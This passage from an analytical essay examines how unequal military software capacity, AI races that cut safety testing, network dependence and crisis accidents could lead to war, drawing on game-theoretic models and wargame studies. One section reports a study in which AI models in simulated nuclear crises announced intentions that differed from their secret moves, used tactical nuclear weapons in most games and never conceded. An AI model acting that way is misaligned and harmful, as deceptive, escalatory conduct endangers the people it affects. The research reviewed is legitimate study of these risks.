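A rising state can try to reassure the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could commit not to abuse such an advantage over its adversaries. It finds this very hard if the adversaries are sure the United States will gain the advantage and abuse it, but more promising if they are uncertain. Fearon notes that a rising state can also give away part of what makes it stronger. A state could easily hand over a copy of an AI model, but its engineers, data and approval process would stay at home, and other states could not be sure it had not kept a better model.

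Large power shifts have also occurred without leading to war. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949, but it did not start a war to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Governments evidently have reasons for caution that these models leave out.

### Races that cut testing

States that fear falling behind may field software before they have tested it properly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to be first with a powerful military technology. Each starts with some research capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*. Safety reduces performance in the race one for one. It is also the probability that the winner can use the technology without a disaster that hurts both states. If *k* is capability minus safety, the chance that A wins is:

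*chance that A wins = e<sup>mk<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>mk<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>mk<sub>B</sub></sup>)*

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and B keeps its technology completely safe. If A does the same, it wins half the time and its expected payoff is 0.5. The table shows what happens if A cuts its safety to 0.8:

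| Decisiveness of a small lead | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Low (*m* = 1) | 55% | 0.44 |
| High (*m* = 10) | 88% | 0.70 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous because greater decisiveness can turn cutting corners from a bad bet into a very good one.

They also consider whether states should know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities lowers the overall risk except when small leads decide the race. This conflicts with Fearon's model, because publishing test results would help two governments agree on who would win a war, but could also lead both to stop testing if the race is close and a small lead would decide it.

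In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a state that is behind takes the most risk when it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits. They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can backfire, because states become willing to use more dangerous versions of it.

Danger can also lead competitors to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own, slower speed. If AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study is pacing, in which the leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up. At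 intermediate risk, either can happen, so expectations matter a great deal.

The firms do better by pacing together than by racing together when the effective yearly disaster risk from racing exceeds the profit growth they give up by pacing. Suppose racing together at full speed raises each firm's profits by 10 percent a year, and safety research moves at 40 percent of full speed. Pacing then lowers profit growth to 4 percent a year, so it is better if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 6 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when each side can hide its newest capabilities for a while, and militaries hide far more than companies do.

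Even an honest safety warning can speed up a race between AI laboratories. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) describes a laboratory that finds a hazard in its own system and must decide whether to tell the public. A warning would also reveal the laboratory's progress to its rival, which may respond by starting its next training run early.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of participants compete in such a race. In each round, a player chose a safe move worth one step or an unsafe move worth one and a half. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate payoff but added to the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

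Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that cautious people would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. They then searched for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. This nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move for a player who was level and had just played safe. The effect of falling behind, which gave the study its title, is less certain because it was statistically significant in one version of the main analysis but not another. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a military that fields untested software may endanger other people.

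All these race models assume that safety slows a state down. This assumption fits software badly because automated tests, for example, let a team release new versions faster. A military with high software capacity may therefore have to give up much less speed to be safe than one that tests by hand. The models fit better where testing can't be automated, as with weapons that need live trials.

### Accidents in a crisis

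Faulty software could start a war that neither government planned. For that to happen, it would have to cause an accident when tension was already high, and the victim would have to mistake the accident for a deliberate attack or feel compelled to respond. Governments can also choose not to retaliate. For example, Iran did not go to full-scale war with the United States after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

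Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, studied an accident with an AI weapon in a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan in which Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. In the first move, they recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers chose at random whether to describe the weapon as accurate or inaccurate, and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon, regardless of their advice, and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then told each team that China wanted either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

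China's attitude affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. This suggests that experts in a crisis care more about what the enemy seems to want than about how good the software is. That would be worrying, because poor test results might not stop anyone from using a weapon. But if the teams divided evenly, each comparison had only about 24 teams on each side, and a study that small can easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points.

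The game also can't measure how much the accident contributed to escalation, because every team faced one. All the teams played the United States, which caused the accident. Whether such a crisis turns into a war depends largely on the other side's response, which the researchers wrote in advance.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played both sides of 21 simulated nuclear crises, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the affected player knew that this was an accident.

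Such accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves. In two of the three cases where a player reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. An accidental step up matters most near the top of the escalation ladder, where players no longer have the room to recover that they would have after a minor provocation.

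The models were also aggressive. Each used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, and none chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. A small change in the scenario, such as adding a deadline, can reverse the result. GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline.

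Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. This is weak support for the theory of preventive war, since the rising power was told in the scenario that its opportunity might not come again, and the theory was probably in the models' training data. All three models are now out of date, and no real citizens or cities were at stake in the games.

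Neither game gave the two sides different abilities to build and update software, so neither tested whether unequal software capacity causes escalation. Wargames can't estimate the probability of war, because their designers choose the crisis and the options. They are better at revealing reactions that planners had not considered. A more useful game would have human players on both sides, vary how often each side can update its software, and include some crises without an accident.

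### Networks that invite a first strike

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, argues that software can make a military stronger but also easier to cripple, because a force that depends on digital networks fights badly when they fail. In a 2016 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, she warns that this capability/vulnerability paradox could tempt an enemy to attack US networks first, or make the United States feel compelled to strike first while its networks still worked.

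The paradox requires both heavy dependence and a weakness that the enemy can exploit. In a later article, Schneider suggests that centralization and reliance on data increase the danger. If so, a single system that every unit uses to share data, as Delta now is in Ukraine, is a more tempting target than a dozen incompatible systems, even though it is much more useful in combat.

Fearon's model shows how large the temptation has to be. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does. No peaceful deal is stable when:

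*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose A would win 65 percent of the time if it struck first and 35 percent if B did, and each side loses 0.1 of the disputed value by fighting. A attacks unless it gets at least 0.55 of that value, and B attacks unless A accepts 0.45 or less, so no division satisfies both. Powell points out that this is another case of a sudden power shift, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first.

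Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. European leaders in 1914 greatly valued striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. An advantage of 10 or 15 points is more plausible, and it would still leave some peaceful deals but make them harder to find.

Frequent updates also make a first strike on a network less attractive. An attacker who has found a secret way in may lose it with the next release, and can't be sure in advance that the attack will work. So software capacity increases a military's dependence on its networks but can reduce the enemy's ability to exploit that dependence. It is dangerous for a force to connect everything but update slowly. Frequent updates may also encourage a strike, however, because an attacker who expects to lose access soon may want to use it at once.

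Militaries can limit the damage by keeping some systems simple and practicing without their networks. Schneider notes in *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* that old technology in US nuclear command was inefficient but less exposed to cyber attack. Commanders already have too little time, and practicing for failure leaves less of it for learning to use the networks well.

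### Why unequal capacity may not be dangerous

In Fearon's model, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, whatever each side's chance of winning. A state with a 90 percent chance gets a better deal than one with a 50 percent chance, but it has just as much to gain from avoiding war. Unequal software capacity therefore does not by itself cause war, but the risk of war rises when relative strength changes quickly or the two sides disagree about it.

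Slow adoption helps with the first problem. The delays that frustrate reformers also give rivals time to notice a change and adjust to it. A military that keeps AI out of nuclear command for ten years can use that time to learn from AI's failures elsewhere. But slow adoption helps most if both sides are slow. If only one is, it falls behind its rival, which might alarm it later, and it keeps using software with known faults.

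Careful testing probably helps more. It makes accidents rarer, and a force that can trace and fix a fault within days can give an angry neighboring state a concrete explanation. Steckler warns that severely cutting the Pentagon's testing, or carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines, could lower the threshold for conflict. Software capacity includes the ability to test, so a crisis with a state that has more of it could be less dangerous.

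A clear lead may discourage competition. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals compete less when one is far ahead, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* notes that news of a leader's progress would discourage its rival from investing if the rival could not catch up. But a lead deters only the weaker side. In 2026 the United States attacked Iran with an overwhelming military advantage, and Iran did not give in. A lead in software is also hard to see, and the period when a state is building a lead may be more dangerous than the period when it has one.

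### What weaker states can do instead

The simplest response is to build large numbers of simple weapons, as Ukraine has done with cheap drones. A large stock improves a state's chance of winning and is easy for others to see, so it reduces the disagreement about strength that prevents a deal in Fearon's model. But building it depends on factories and imported parts, and a rival with better software may find one method that defeats thousands of identical drones.

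Cyber attack is attractive to a weaker state because it hits what the stronger side depends on most and doesn't need a large industry. But it works poorly as a threat, because a state that names the network it can break into tells the owner where to look. The state therefore has to keep its access secret, which limits its value as a deterrent. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber operations on a crisis depends on the circumstances. In one mechanism it describes, Pressure Release, they calm the crisis by letting a government retaliate without firing anything. In an acute crisis, the same ability could tempt a weaker state to attack before it loses its chance.

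A weaker state could also threaten the stronger side's ability to build AI. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to keep the United States and China cooperating through the threat that each could sabotage or destroy the other's data centers. This might discourage either side from rushing for a decisive lead, but it would give both another target for a first strike.

Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. In the first example, A wanted at least 0.6 and B would offer no more than 0.5. If B's nuclear threat raised A's expected cost from 0.1 to 0.3, A would settle for 0.4 and the two could reach a deal. But A has to believe the threat, and carrying it out could destroy B as well.

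Giving people less control over a nuclear threat can make it more believable. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race would encourage such automation. Automation would be especially dangerous for a state that turned to nuclear threats because its software was weak, since it would be among the least able to build and test an automated launch system safely.
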